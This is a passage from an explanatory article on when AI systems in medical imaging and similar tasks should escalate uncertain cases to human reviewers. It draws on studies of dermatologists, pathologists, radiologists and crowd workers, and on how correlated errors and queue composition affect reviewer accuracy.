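| 0.6 to 0.7 | 70 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 190 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 190 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

With no escalation there are 250 errors. Escalation brings the total down to 190, and escalating everything pushes it back up to 200.

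Escalation can prevent errors and still not be worth its cost. In the lowest band, 200 reviews prevent 30 errors. If an error costs as much as five reviews, preventing those errors saves the cost of only 150 reviews. Under the earlier rule, the reviewer's advantage must exceed the relative cost of a review, so this system should escalate nothing. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the system should escalate cases below 0.75. With a perfect reviewer, that threshold would be 0.95.

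Konuk and colleagues tried seven ways of building the model, and each did better in combination with doctors than the model or the doctors alone. The best referral rate varied widely. It was about 5% of exams with temperature scaling and 40% with a method that trains several networks together. On exams from ultrasound devices not seen in training, the best combinations raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed cancers and false alarms, by about 4% over doctors or model alone, with doctors reading only a quarter of the exams.

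These figures are somewhat too favorable because the researchers picked the best referral rate after seeing the results on the test patients. Konuk and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold chosen at one set of hospitals may not suit another. In unfamiliar hospitals, their systems needed doctors to read more of the exams.

### Skin images that every network got wrong

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall in human accuracy. They trained neural networks of five designs to sort images of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. All five designs got the same 823 images wrong. When the researchers shuffled each network's errors at random, they usually found zero to three such images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the images that every network had got wrong and 80 that every network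 had got right.

| | Every network right | Every network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matched the label | 49 of 74 (66.2%) | 45 of 152 (29.6%) |
| Agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |
| Melanomas recognised | 90% | 53% |

(As before, a kappa of 0 means chance agreement. The counts leave out images without a usable majority diagnosis.)

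A real escalation queue would probably show a smaller fall, because the researchers chose these images by the networks' errors rather than by low confidence. A queue would leave out images the network got wrong with high confidence. It would also include many that the network got right with low confidence, and the difficult group in this comparison has none of those.

Wrong labels could also produce this pattern. If a label is wrong, networks and dermatologists who all give the correct diagnosis will seem to share an error. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 difficult images, and tissue analysis had confirmed 245 of those labels. Wrong labels therefore probably explain little of the fall.

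Poor images are a more likely cause. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, and such images were more common in the difficult group. The researchers excluded them, but milder blur could still have misled both the networks and the dermatologists. Poor images do make cases harder for a reviewer, though a new photograph might remove the difficulty.

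The dermatologists were right on only 30% of the difficult images, but the networks were right on none of them, so handing these images to a dermatologist would still have improved accuracy.

### Lung cases where the model did better

People can also do worse than a system on the cases it is least sure about. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the model's answer and once without, with a four-week break between rounds. On the hardest third of the cases, unaided pathologists were right 60.4% of the time and the model 94.1%.

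That comparison is unfair to the pathologists, because the researchers defined the hardest third as the cases these same pathologists most often got wrong. The bias is the opposite of that in the skin study, where images were chosen based on the networks' mistakes. Sorting the cases by the model's confidence is fairer and closer to what an escalation rule does.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Pathologists right, unaided | Pathologists right, with the model's answer |
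|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 242 | 93.8% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| Middle | 209 | 100% | 85.8% | 93.3% |
| High | 207 | 100% | 88.0% | 95.5% |

As with the ovarian tumours, people did worse where the model was less confident, but here the model was still more accurate than they were. All 15 of its errors were in the low-confidence group, so a threshold could have sent them all to a pathologist. But in the 120 unaided readings of those 15 cases, the pathologists were right only 34 times (28%), compared with about 80% of the time on the other cases in the group. If the whole group had been escalated, a typical pathologist working alone would have corrected about four of the model's errors and added about 45 new ones.

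The model's advantage might be smaller elsewhere. The trial took place at one hospital, and pathologists had already found 99 of the cases uncertain during surgery. Half of the participants were junior. Over all cases, junior pathologists were right 76% of the time without help and senior ones 91%, so escalating to a senior colleague would have done less harm. Pathologists also routinely use further stains, molecular tests and clinical records, while the model uses only the standard slide.

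### Referral in breast screening

In breast screening, radiologists seem to have done better than the AI on the referred exams. Leibig and colleagues simulated referral using German radiologists' original decisions. The results are from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
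| AI | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when certain, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The table covers all exams, but it also shows whether radiologists or the AI did better on the referred ones. When the AI works alone, its cut-off for flagging cancer lies between the two thresholds outside which its results are classified as certain. It therefore gives the same answers on the certain exams whether or not a radiologist reads the rest. This means the combination's entire lead over the AI, 5.2 points on cancers and 3.0 on healthy women, comes from radiologists doing better on the referred exams. Likewise, the combination's lead over a single radiologist comes from the exams the AI classified as certain.

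The data favour the radiologists, however. The researchers counted only cancers that screening had detected, so a cancer that everyone missed at the time did not count against the radiologists, and the AI got no credit for spotting it. The radiologists had also made their decisions years earlier, in an ordinary sequence of exams. Radiologists who knew that an AI had failed to decide might read the same scans differently.

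### What to tell the reviewer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested how such knowledge affects people. They asked 198 participants, recruited online, whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model had deferred all 80 photographs to people, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right on exactly half. For each photograph, they told participants that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither.

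Participants who received no message were right 58.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, although individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of a broader set of photographs correctly. Participants told only that the model had deferred were right 61.9% of the time. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy, from 60.2% in the two conditions without it to 57.8% in the two with it.

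Predictions did harm because people and the model tended to get the same photographs wrong. When participants could not see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Since they already answered correctly on most of the photographs the model got right, its correct predictions could improve few of their answers. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on the photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

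If the two effects stayed the same size, showing people the system's predictions would help on balance once the system was right on more than 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 63% of the escalated cases. In the running example it is right on 65% of them, so showing its predictions would make almost no difference.

Treating these participants' answers as correct would also have overstated the model's accuracy. Without seeing its predictions, the participants agreed with the model on about 58% of the photographs, but the model was right on only 50%.

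Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the message. Even so, the researchers do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks.

When people make the same errors as a model, they can also appear to trust it blindly. In the lung trial, pathologists who saw a wrong answer from the model gave the same answer in 93 of 120 readings. But in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the model's help. They had been right on their own in 34 readings, and in 12 of those they switched to the model's wrong answer. Hiding the model's answer would have prevented those 12 mistakes but not the other 81.

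### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a reviewer and a system is weaker evidence if both have looked at the same image. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1% if the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent.

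Suppose instead that when the doctor wrongly flags a healthy person, the AI also does so half the time, because both react to the same shadow on the image. Two flags then raise the probability of disease to only about 9%. A doctor who assumed the two errors were independent would be almost certain of a diagnosis that was probably wrong.

Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and their model makes it possible to work out when it does more harm than the AI's information does good. Imagine that a person's estimate averages h equally useful cues and the AI's estimate averages a cues. A share λ of the AI's cues are ones the person already has. Someone who treats the two estimates as independent combines them as if there were h + a different cues, so each shared cue counts twice. If each cue has an error variance of 1, a cue counted once adds 1 to the variance of the total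 and a cue counted twice adds 4. The combined estimate then has an error variance of

(h + a + 2λa) / (h + a)².

The person's own estimate has an error variance of 1/h (leaving aside any prior knowledge). The AI's advice makes the person less accurate when the first expression is larger than 1/h, which happens when

λ > 1/2 + a/(2h).

For example, a reviewer might have 40 cues and the AI 20, of which the reviewer already has 18. The reviewer then shares 0.9 of the AI's cues, above the limit of 0.75. A reviewer who counts the shared cues twice would believe that the combined estimate rests on 60 separate cues, but it would be only as accurate as one based on 37.5, which is worse than ignoring the AI. If the two shared fewer than 15 cues, the advice would help even a reviewer who made this mistake.

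The model is a simplification, and people do not always give advice this much weight. Bondi and colleagues found that seeing an AI's prediction raised people's agreement with it by only 8 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own answers and 4.5 points when they were confident, and reviewers are likely to be unsure about many escalated cases.

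Reviewers also differ in how well they judge when to rely on themselves. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. But the average gain was only 0.52 percentage points, and the link with calibration was not statistically significant when Martin measured calibration in more detail. Training reviewers to judge their own reliability may be worthwhile, but this study is only weak evidence for it.

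### A queue with a different mix of cases

An escalation rule can also change how common a disease is among the cases a reviewer sees. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected 758 screening mammograms, half from women who had cancer. Three radiologists read them without knowing the proportion. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions with those made in the original screening, where cancer was rare.

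| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. The AI had been set up for ordinary screening, and its advice partly reversed this shift. Other differences may have contributed, since the original decisions came from different radiologists, who also knew about earlier biopsies and reported symptoms.

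Such a shift makes sense in a queue with many cancers but would cause many unnecessary recalls where cancer is rare. Among 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, radiologists would find two more cancers at the study radiologists' recall rates than at the original rates, but would also recall about 300 more healthy women.

Systems that escalate by risk create queues in which cancer is more common. The trial of 31,301 women described earlier used such a system, and both cancer detection and recalls rose. This could be because radiologists were more willing to recall women or because they had more time for each scan. Systems that escalate by uncertainty don't necessarily make cancer more common in the queue. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among their referred exams as among all exams, because the AI set aside confident positives as well as confident negatives. A radiologist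 who assumed that a referral meant a higher risk of cancer would recall too many of those women. Reviewers therefore need to know how common the disease is in their queue as well as why the cases were escalated.

### Who does better on the escalated cases

Human accuracy on difficult cases is a poor guide to whether a system should escalate them.

| Cases | People right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
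| Skin images that every network got wrong | 29.6% | 0% |
| Wildlife photographs that the model deferred | 58.4% | 50% |
| Lung cases with low model confidence | 77.0% | 93.8% |

The table shows that people can be wrong on most cases and still make fewer errors than the system, or be right on three quarters of them and make more. It does not show how large the human advantage would be in practice, because the 0% and the 50% follow from how the researchers chose the images. Escalation reduces errors only if reviewers do better than the system on the cases it hands over, whether or not they find those cases harder than others.

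An organisation can measure this advantage on a sample of escalated cases. The reviewer and the system must answer separately, and the correct answers must come from something other than the reviewer's verdict, such as a biopsy or later follow-up. If exactly one of the two is right in 60 of 200 cases, the sample will give the difference in their accuracy to within about 8 percentage points. The organisation would need to repeat the test from time to time, because reviewers' accuracy can change too. Mou and colleagues identified nine people in a photo-labelling project who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

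If the reviewers have no advantage over the system, the organisation can send the cases to someone more skilled or give the reviewers information that the system lacks. For a doubtful lung case, another stain may be more useful than another person looking at the same slide.
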